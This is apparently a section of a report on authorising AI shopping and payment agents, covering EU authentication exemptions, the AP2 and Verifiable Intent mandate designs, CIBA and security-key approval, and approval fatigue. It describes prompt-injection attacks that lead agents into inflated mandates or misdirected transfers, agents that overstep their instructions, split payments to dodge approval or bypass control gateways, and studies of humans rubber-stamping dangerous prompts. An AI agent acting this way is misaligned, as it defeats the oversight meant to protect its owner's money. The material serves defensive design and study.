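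For phones and other devices that also run unrelated software, the rules require the bank's measures to include separate secure execution environments and a way to ensure that nobody has altered the device or the software. Attestation is one way to check for alterations.

The elements must also be independent, so that a breach of one does not compromise the others. A person who gives her agent both her banking PIN and the use of her signing key undermines this independence, because an attacker could then misuse both through a single prompt injection.

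For online payments, the regulation adds dynamic linking, which has four parts:

1. The payer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee she agreed to.
4. Any change to either one invalidates the code.

Suppose a payer approves €199 for a shoe shop. If malware changes the amount to €299 or substitutes another payee, the authentication code no longer works. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen, because a correct code is little use if malware has shown the payer a false price.

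Dynamic linking is similar to having a person sign a hash of an action, but it covers less. The authentication code need not depend on the goods, so an agent could order the wrong shoes from the same shop at the same price and the code would still be valid.

### When a bank may skip authentication

The regulation lets banks skip strong customer authentication for several kinds of payment. These are the ones most relevant to agents:

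| Exemption | Condition | Amount limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | Few or small payments since the last authentication | €30 per payment |
| Low risk | Low fraud rate and no warning signs | €100, €250 or €500 |
| Trusted payee | The payer has put the payee on a list at her bank | None |
| Recurring payment | Same payee and same amount each time | None |
| Company payment | A dedicated process, closed to consumers, that the authorities consider equally secure | None |

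The payer still has to authenticate when she creates or changes a list of trusted payees or a series of recurring payments.

The limit for low-risk payments depends on the provider's fraud rate, which is the value of its fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all its online payments of the same type over 90 days.

| Payment up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
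|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A card issuer with €400,000 of fraud in €1 billion of online card payments has a fraud rate of 0.04%, so it may exempt the payment for the €199 shoes but not one for a €300 coat. If its rate exceeds a band's maximum for two consecutive quarters, it must stop using the exemption in that band.

The provider also has to check each payment as it happens. The exemption does not apply if the check finds abnormal spending, unusual information about the device or software, signs of malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee. An agent that shops at night from a data centre in another country could easily trigger several of these warnings while doing what its owner wanted.

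The exemptions depend on the amount, the payee, the history of fraud or the process a company uses, so none applies simply because a key is hard to copy. A bank could treat proof of an attested agent key as reassuring in its risk analysis, but the proof would not raise the €30 or €500 limit.

The rules are lighter for agents that only read an account. A bank may show the user her balance and the past 90 days of payments without strong authentication, except on first use and when more than 180 days have passed since she last authenticated for this purpose. If a separate service collects her account data, it may do so at most four times in 24 hours when she isn't actively asking, unless she and the bank agree to more.

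### Five purchases of €28

Suppose an agent makes five online purchases of €28 each, shortly after its owner last authenticated. Each purchase is below the €30 limit for the low-value exemption, but the exemption also requires that the earlier payments since the last authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) publishes answers to questions about the regulation. EBA's *Contactless payments at point of sale* confirms that a provider may choose either cumulative limit. Its wording of the €100 limit differs slightly from the regulation's, however, and this changes the result:

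| Purchase | Earlier purchases | Including this one | €100 limit as in the regulation | €100 limit as in EBA's answer | Limit of five payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | €28 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 2 | €28 | €56 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 3 | €56 | €84 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 4 | €84 | €112 | Exempt | Authenticate | Exempt |
| 5 | €112 | €140 | Authenticate | Exempt, as the count has restarted | Exempt |

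Under the regulation, only previous payments count toward the €100 limit. If each payment is *p* euros, the payer must authenticate at the first payment *n* for which (*n* − 1)*p* > 100. When *p* is 28, that is the fifth payment. The EBA's answer instead requires the sum of all exempt payments, including the current one, to stay below €100. The fourth payment would bring that sum to €112, so the payer has to authenticate then. Under the limit on the number of payments, she doesn't have to authenticate for any of the five.

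A provider may also decide payment by payment, but it must then check both limits and authenticate the payer as soon as either is reached, according to EBA's *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption*. For these purchases, that again means authenticating at the fourth or fifth. Failed purchases need not count towards the limits, according to another EBA answer.

These limits also cap what a misled agent can spend under this exemption. By the regulation's wording, an attacker could make four payments of €25 and one of €30, totaling €130, before the payer must authenticate. If the limit is on the number of payments instead, the attacker could make six payments of €30, totaling €180.

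These limits set when a bank may skip authentication, but it can always require it sooner. The EBA says that if the shop's provider wants to use an exemption and the payer's provider does not, the payer's provider decides. An agent that makes purchases while its owner is asleep therefore can't rely on an exemption, even for a €5 purchase.

### AP2 with the person present

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification current in August 2026, describes what the agent, the shop and the payment companies must sign and check. It leaves the catalogue and the shopping itself to other protocols.

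AP2 calls its signed statements mandates. An open mandate, like the mandates in Ganesan's design, sets limits for purchases the agent has not yet chosen. A closed mandate covers one exact purchase. Each purchase needs a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant what the buyer agreed to, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies how much to pay and to whom.

When the user is present, a purchase goes roughly like this:

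1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of it with the items and the price.
2. The agent sends the details to a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary code controls, not a language model.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the purchase, authenticates her, for example by fingerprint, and signs both closed mandates.
4. The credential provider, such as the wallet that holds her card, verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
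5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart it signed and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor verifies the payment mandate before it processes the payment.

The same value links the two closed mandates:

`checkout_hash` = `transaction_id` = H(signed cart)

If the agent or the merchant changes the cart after the user approves it, the hash changes and the checks fail. This goes further than dynamic linking because it protects the items as well as the amount and the payee. The merchant and the payment companies also return signed receipts, which can be used with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

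AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The checks must therefore run in deterministic code, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to customers.

### AP2 with the person absent

If the user will be away, she signs open mandates. A simplified version of the documentation's example for payment is:

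```
maximum amount:  20000 cents (USD)
payee:           Demo Merchant
valid for:       1 hour
agent key:       QpSyxPQH...
linked to:       the open checkout mandate
```

The linked checkout mandate allows one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from the same shop. When the agent finds the sneakers at $199, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, and the merchant receives the two checkout mandates. Both check that the agent's key is the one in the open mandate and that the purchase is within the limits.

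Like a key-bound token, the open mandate is tied to a key, so someone who has only a copy of the mandate cannot use it. AP2 also recommends the shortest validity period that lets the agent finish its task.

Other limits can restrict the payment method and the payment date, or allow repeated purchases within a total budget. For a list of goods, the documentation suggests checking the cart as a flow problem. Each requirement supplies a quantity, which can flow only to cart items that the user accepts for it. The cart passes if

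maximum flow = total quantity required = total quantity in the cart.

If the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, a cart with red shoes and socks passes. A cart with red shoes and blue shoes fails because only one pair can meet the shoe requirement and nothing meets the sock requirement.

The documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, which looks like dollars. If one program wrote 20000 to mean $200 and another read it as dollars, the limit would become $20,000. Developers need to settle which unit applies before they rely on the limits.

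AP2 also tries to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. The agent must wait for a signed rejection of one purchase before it tries another under the same mandate. This rule alone would not stop a malicious agent. The security guidance allows payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but does not require it. If a mandate has a budget, however, whoever checks the budget must keep a running total of the purchases under that mandate.

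### Can an open mandate replace the payer's authentication?

In AP2's human-present mode, the user sees the exact amount and payee, and her signature covers both. Signing this way with a fingerprint and a key on her phone could plausibly meet the European rules if her bank accepts it as strong customer authentication.

An open mandate is harder to reconcile with the rules on payer authentication. The user may well authenticate with two elements when she signs it, but a limit of "up to €200" and a choice of three shops don't specify a transaction's amount or payee. The agent's later signature shows only that the agent used its key. It adds nothing the payer knows, such as a password, and no fingerprint from her, and the regulation has no provision allowing an agent's signature to replace her authentication.

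The problem is smaller if she knows the details in advance. For tickets that will cost exactly €160 from one seller, she could set the minimum and maximum to €160 and name only that seller. The regulation also lets a payer authenticate a batch of payments, but the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. If she consents to blocking an exact amount on her card, the code must match that amount. A €200 block for one named shop might therefore suit an agent that is waiting for a price to fall, although the regulation was not written for that use.

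For other purchases, the bank needs an exemption. The agent could buy a €20 book under the low-value rule or the €199 shoes under the low-risk rule. Groceries that cost a different amount each week would not count as a recurring payment, even though an AP2 budget can allow them.

The trusted-payee exemption may be the most useful for agents because it has no limit on the amount. The payer has to create the list of trusted payees through her bank, so a list of shops in an AP2 mandate is not enough. She could add a supermarket to the bank's list and use a mandate to limit what the agent spends there. The bank's list alone would let any payment to that supermarket skip strong authentication, so the mandate would provide most of the protection against an overspending agent.

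The agent can compare shops and fill the cart while the user is away, but if no exemption applies, the user has to come back and authenticate before the agent can finish the purchase.

### Keys and step-up approval in AP2

The AP2 specification requires an open mandate to include the agent's public key, but it does not specify how securely the private key must be stored. General rules for verifying mandates are in a separate document, the Agent Authorization framework.

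How the agent's key is stored matters more when the user is absent. A thief who copies a software key and the open mandate can sign purchases from his own computer until the mandate expires. He has to stay within the mandate's limits, so he could not spend $5,000 under the sneaker mandate. But if a mandate allows any goods from a large marketplace, he might buy something he can resell and have it sent to himself.

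Under AP2, either the user's own credential or the company that provides her agent can sign the mandates, so the signature may not come from her device. When the company signs for her, merchants and payment companies accept the signature because the company is on a list they trust, and they rely on it to have shown her the purchase and obtained her consent. Someone who stole the company's key could presumably sign mandates for many users, so storing that key securely may matter more than securing any single agent's key.

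When the user is present for a purchase, AP2 lets the card issuer, the credential provider, the merchant or another party demand step-up approval. They can use 3-D Secure, the existing system through which a card issuer asks a cardholder to confirm an online payment. The user answers on a trusted surface, such as her banking app, so the agent can't answer for her.

When the payer is absent, the merchant or the credential provider can return the error `unresolved_constraint`, and she then has to approve the exact purchase herself. A merchant might return this error if, for example, her instructions do not identify a specific product.

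These rules let each party ask but do not define when it should. A credential provider could ask more often when an agent has a software key, if it could reliably tell. It could also ignore the key and decide by price. The payment mandate has an optional field for risk signals that the trusted surface collects, and providers can consider these.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a similar design with Google and published it in March 2026. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft, version 0.1, and builds a chain of three signed layers:

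| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity, the last four digits of her card and her device's public key | About a year |
| 2, immediate mode | User's device key | The final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, autonomous mode | User's device key | Limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous mode only | Agent's key | The final cart for the merchant and the final payment for the card network | About 5 minutes |

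In immediate mode, a user might approve three tennis balls for $5.99. The second layer doesn't name an agent key, so the agent can forward the user's approval but has no authority to choose anything. In autonomous mode, the user might ask for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. The agent then chooses the products and signs the third layer.

Anyone checking an autonomous purchase can verify that the second and third layers are each signed with the key specified in the layer before. The second layer specifies the agent's key twice, once for the checkout and once for the payment, and the two must be identical. The agent also signs separate statements for the merchant and the card network. Both statements must contain the same hash of the cart, which lets the network check the payment without seeing what is in the cart.

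The five-minute limit on the third layer gives little protection against a stolen agent key. A thief can keep signing new third layers until the second layer expires, which may take 30 days. In AP2's sneaker example, the thief would have an hour at most. A month is reasonable for an agent that watches prices, but it makes holding the key in hardware more useful.

Mastercard's overview puts key management and provisioning outside the scope of Verifiable Intent, although a separate security model document discusses key management. The format calls the user's key a device key, but a merchant would need further evidence to know whether the key can leave the device.

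Companies can automatically check the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. If the agent mistakenly buys a child's racket from the right shop within the price limit, the purchase could pass all the automatic checks. In a dispute, the signed record would still help the buyer show what she had asked for.

*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), written for Mastercard, says that merchants can use the record to assess whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation. This leaves the decision to the parties, as AP2 does. Mastercard does not claim that the design complies with PSD2 or its authentication rules, so a European bank would have to assess this itself.

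### The August 2026 security analysis of AP2

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 of AP2 and listed 48 threats. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own systems with five arrangements of agents and tools. Their attacks show what could go wrong in such systems, but not how often it happens in practice.

Their main conclusion is that a valid signature does not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. AP2 protects signed mandates, but not the product descriptions, tool results and messages that influence what the agent puts in them.

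In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. A faulty update has weakened the agent's check for mandates that exceed her request. A dishonest merchant's product text and price quote lead the agent to propose an $80 limit with no restriction on the payee. The screen describes the extra $30 as a margin for checkout, and she signs. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and all the signatures are genuine.

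This weakens AP2's defense against prompt injection. According to the documentation, an agent may be misled, and the limits in the mandate are meant to bound the damage. That works if an attacker reaches the agent after the user has signed sensible limits, but in the camera example the attacker influences the limits.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state clearly when the payee is unrestricted, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. That limit must reach the surface without relying on the agent, for instance by having the user type it in. They also want ordinary code, not a model's instructions, to determine when the agent must raise an objection.

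Dynamic linking would help with the camera too. If the bank required authentication for the final payment, the user would see the $80 amount just before paying and could refuse. But a bank that applied the low-risk exemption might not ask her to authenticate.

The analysis also covers three threats involving keys: theft of the user's, agent's or merchant's signing key; an agent key whose origin nobody can verify; and missing attestation for the smaller agents to which a shopping agent delegates parts of its work.

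None of these key threats is among the eight that Aviv and colleagues rate as high risk. The scoring method partly explains this. They calculate

score = 0.97 × (*B* + *A*) / 2

where *B* measures ordinary severity and *A* measures how much features typical of agents, such as autonomy and tool use, add to the risk. Both range from 0 to 10, and a high rating starts at 7.0. Misleading the agent before the user signs has *B* = 8.3 and *A* = 6.5, so it scores 7.2. Replaying a mandate has a higher *B* of 8.9 but an *A* of only 4.0 with a single agent, so it scores 6.3 and counts as medium.

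Even a threat with the maximum *B* of 10 needs an *A* of about 4.5 to reach the high band. By default, key theft scores zero on two of the ten features that make up *A*, unpredictable model behaviour and self-modification. The ranking helps identify risks that agents add to payments, but it is weak evidence that key storage matters less than the eight high-rated threats.

In one high-rated threat, an attacker could falsify the risk signals that accompany a payment, which the analysis describes as unsigned, to influence whether a payment company asks the user for step-up approval. A company that relaxed its checks for agents with strong keys would face the same problem if it accepted an agent's unverified claim about how its key is stored instead of requiring attestation.

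### The transfer to the FIDO Alliance

Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, but neither is a finished FIDO standard. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* reported in April 2026 that the alliance will review both designs and develop them further.

This work belongs to the Payments Technical Working Group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. A second group, on agentic authentication, covers how users delegate actions to agents and how services can tell whether the user or the agent acted. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The AP2 project expects both groups to help standardise the protocol, while its code and documentation stay in a public repository.

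The alliance wants users to be able to authorise agents with phishing-resistant methods and without exposing their credentials. A payment company may want evidence about the agent's key as well as the user's. Since both designs use the same signed format and link each purchase to a hash of the cart, the alliance could plausibly combine them. It would still have to decide whether an agent's authority lasts an hour or a month, and whether a company may sign on a user's behalf.

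## Approval by security key in company workflows

A company whose agents pay suppliers can, like an AP2 user, set limits in advance or have a person approve each payment. In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 (a login company) and Yubico (which makes security keys called YubiKeys) announced a system that combines the two approaches. Agents handle routine work alone, and a person approves high-risk actions by touching a security key.

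### A transfer of $500,000

The companies' example is a $500,000 transfer to "Vendor X". IBM describes the system in its announcement, and Yubico published a longer version that Kaul of IBM Consulting co-wrote. Steps 5 and 6 below follow Auth0's documentation instead:

1. An agent built on IBM's watsonx software proposes the transfer.
2. A consent engine, which applies the company's policy, classes the transfer as high risk and holds it.
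3. Auth0 sends the responsible person a request that reads "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X".
4. She reviews the request and touches her YubiKey to approve it.
5. Auth0 issues an access token that contains the details of the transfer.
6. The payment system compares the token with the transfer and moves the money.

Step 3 uses Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard for starting a request on one device and approving it on another. Ordinary OpenID logins usually redirect the user's browser, but with CIBA the program contacts the authorization server directly, according to Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA)*. An agent running on a server can therefore ask for approval without a user at that machine.

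Kaul suggests requiring approval for large transfers, payments to new counterparties, access to highly sensitive documents, deployment of code to critical systems and security actions that could interrupt a service. A company that sets an amount threshold should probably also limit the total, as the EU's low-value exemption does, so that an agent can't avoid approval by splitting a large transfer into smaller payments.

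### What Auth0 documents and what the vendors claim

| Part of the system | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Policy classes the transfer as high risk | Announcements by IBM and Yubico |
| A named person receives the request through CIBA | Auth0's documentation |
| She sees the amount and the payee | Auth0's documentation |
| She confirms with a security key | Announcements only |
| The token contains the approved details | Auth0's documentation |
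| The payment system refuses any other transfer | Auth0 leaves this check to the customer |

Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* sets out the approval in nine steps. The agent's software looks up the approver's user ID and sends Auth0 a request with a field called `authorization_details`, in the same format that Ganesan uses for mandates. With invented field names, the field might contain:

```
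"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment",
  "amount": "500000 USD",
  "payee": "Vendor X"
}]
```

Auth0 notifies the approver, whose device fetches and displays these details. Meanwhile, the agent's software polls Auth0 for her answer. The software receives an access token with the same details if she approves, or an error if she declines.

Auth0 checks only that the `type` is one the company has registered. The payment system itself has to check that the amount and payee match the approval. If it only checks that the token is valid, the agent could use an approval for Vendor X to pay someone else. None of the nine steps makes the token single-use, so the payment system should also record which approvals it has already used.

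CIBA requires the approver to answer each request and does not store their consent. However, the agent's software can request a refresh token along with the access token. The company should not allow this for a single transfer, because a refresh token could extend the agent's access after the payment.

The requesting software supplies the approver's user ID, so a misled agent that controls this field could send the request to a colleague who approves everything. The consent engine should instead choose the approver from a fixed list.

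The security key is the least documented part. Auth0's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* lists a phone app notification and an email with a link to a web page as the two ways to reach the approver, and recommends the app because email is more vulnerable to phishing. A company could plausibly add a security key to its own app or to the web page, but neither announcement explains how the system adds one.

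If the key signs a hash of the transfer, as in Ganesan's design, an auditor can link the approval to the payment using the signature alone. If the key only signs a login, the auditor has to rely on Auth0's records for that link. According to Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows*, Yubico's 5.8 firmware lets a key authorize individual actions, but this feature relies on a developer preview of a WebAuthn signing extension.

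Kaul claims that the touch shows the approver is physically present, ties the approval to a verified identity, and prevents anyone from replaying or remotely manipulating it. A fresh challenge prevents replay, but a YubiKey has no screen, so malware on the approver's computer might show one transfer while the key signs an approval for another. IT Brief New Zealand calls the system a "proposed setup", and the announcements name no customer and report no results.

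### HYPR's AgentPass

AgentPass, which the login company HYPR launched in November 2026, puts a gateway between a company's agents and its tools. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports that the gateway keeps the tools' credentials and gives agents short-lived tokens for particular tools. For a sensitive operation, the gateway sends an approval request to the agent's human supervisor, who approves with a passkey.

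*You May Be Able To See Your AI Agents* (Simic, 2026), by HYPR's chief executive, describes a payment example much like IBM's. In it, the security team requires a supervisor's approval for any payment above $10,000. The manager who owns the agent names herself as supervisor and chooses a backup. She can add restrictions but cannot relax the company's rule, and the agent waits if no named approver is available.

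The AgentPass gateway holds the payment until the supervisor approves it. This could protect a payment system that can't read the approval details in an Auth0 token, but only if every payment goes through the gateway. Simic warns that an agent that can bypass the gateway has escaped the company's control. AgentPass can route and block coding agents' traffic on macOS, but on Windows 11 it mainly reports their activity, so a company with Windows machines would need another way to block that traffic.

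These are also vendor claims. HYPR does not specify whether the supervisor's passkey may sync between devices, which affects how strong the approval is.

### The strength of the approver's credential

A device-bound agent key adds little to an approval that anyone could give. The approver's credential therefore needs its own assessment:

| Form of approval | What the company can verify | Who else could have given it |
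|---|---|---|
| Click in the agent's chat | The answer came through that chat | The agent, malware or anyone using the session |
| Button in a phone app | The answer came from the enrolled app | Someone with access to the unlocked phone |
| Synced passkey | Someone used the private key, normally after a fingerprint or PIN | Someone who took over the cloud account or persuaded the owner to share the passkey |
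| Attested security key with a PIN | A known model of key signed after a touch and a PIN | Someone with both the key and the PIN |

NIST's levels for human logins make a similar distinction, since a synced passkey can't reach AAL3 but a suitable hardware key can.

A Yubico product manager argues in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that synced passkeys improve on older methods, but that high-risk approvals need hardware. He also claims that the signature lets a security team prove exactly which employee approved an action. Whether it does depends on how the company issued the key, because attestation identifies the key's model, not its owner. The signature looks the same if the company posted the key without checking who received it, or if the owner lends it to an assistant.

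Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face recognition, told the Authenticate 2026 conference that a passkey alone can't show whether a human or an agent gave the approval, Biometric Update reports. This concern is reasonable for a passkey stored in software on a computer that the agent controls, but less convincing for a security key, because software can't touch the key. The Yubico manager warns that deepfakes can defeat face checks on phones. Each man works for a company that competes with the method he criticises, but both weaknesses could matter to someone approving a $500,000 transfer.

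### What a signature leaves open

The right approver may still misunderstand the request. Suppose the agent has read a forged invoice that gives a new bank account for Vendor X, a regular supplier. The request shows a familiar name and a plausible amount, so the approver touches her key. The $500,000 goes to the thief even though the signature and the token are both genuine.

Dynamic linking, the EU rule that ties an approval to the amount and payee, would help here only if the payee details on her screen included the account number. A better request would show the old and new account numbers together and mark the change. Kaul's list of high-risk actions includes payments to new counterparties, but a known supplier's new account might not count as a new counterparty under a company's policy.

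In simulations without human subjects, *Approve What, Exactly?* found that approvals worked better when they covered the exact action and trusted software displayed it, and that a second device added no measurable benefit. A security key still protects against someone who has stolen the approver's password. But a company that already has secure logins may gain more from improving the approval screen than from buying better keys.

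### Approval fatigue

Attackers were exploiting careless approvals before companies used agents. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* describes criminals who have a user's password and use it to send hundreds of login prompts to the user's phone. The user may press accept by accident or just to stop the prompts. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that in Microsoft's studies, about 1% of users accepted a simple approval request on the first try.

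CISA's remedy is number matching, where the user types a number from the login screen into her phone, so a user who isn't logging in has no number to type. In a related method, the user compares codes on two screens. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare and Confirm Method* (2024) found this more secure than a plain prompt, but concluded that users need clearer designs and more education to detect attacks reliably.

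Neither method transfers easily to agents. Someone who supervises agents expects requests she did not start, and a misled agent could send her the number along with a convincing explanation. Auth0 limits each customer to 500 CIBA requests a minute across the whole company's account, so one agent could still send one approver hundreds of requests.

NIST warns of a "severe risk of consent fatigue" even without an attacker. Users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST argues that this habit undermines the accountability that approval was supposed to provide. IBM and Yubico promise "non-repudiation", meaning proof of approval that the approver can't later deny. Consent fatigue is a serious objection to that promise, because a company could prove that an employee touched the key a hundred times without knowing whether she read any of the requests.

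In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 95% of participants expected services to notify them of logins, but over 90% did not want a notification every time, and 15% explicitly mentioned fatigue. The time each prompt takes is a smaller problem. *DuoLungo* (2026) studied 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, in the 2024–2025 academic year and found that they took nearly eight seconds on average to approve a login notification. A hundred approvals would take about 13 minutes at that speed, but eight seconds is hardly enough time to check a supplier's bank details.

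### Evidence from coding agents

Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents because they ask for permission much more often than a payment agent should. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the August figure was 97%. Anthropic did not publish the number of users or prompts behind either rate, so the rise may reflect a change in who used the product or what it asked permission to do.

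In August, Anthropic also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people think harder about one substantial proposal than about a series of small ones.

Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to measure how often people miss dangerous requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

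The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also used the results to promote auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. On 52 real actions where an agent had exceeded its instructions, the March version of the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

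Other studies also found that people approve many harmful actions, though the rates differ. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study from August 2026, showed participants actions that went beyond the agent's task. The 34 people in its human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238 such actions (40.3%). In the initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group.

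In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (May 2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. These are self-reports from a small sample, but they fit the experimental results.

Poor information makes careful review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026), a survey, found that most approval prompts in deployed products show only a raw command on a single line.

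A company can keep approval prompts from becoming routine by requiring them for only a few large transfers each day. But asking less often is unlikely to be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

The company would also take a risk if it let its consent engine stop asking about suppliers whose payments the approver always accepts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an October study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. If the engine treated a hundred hurried approvals of Vendor X as permission to pay it automatically, nobody would see the request with the new bank account.
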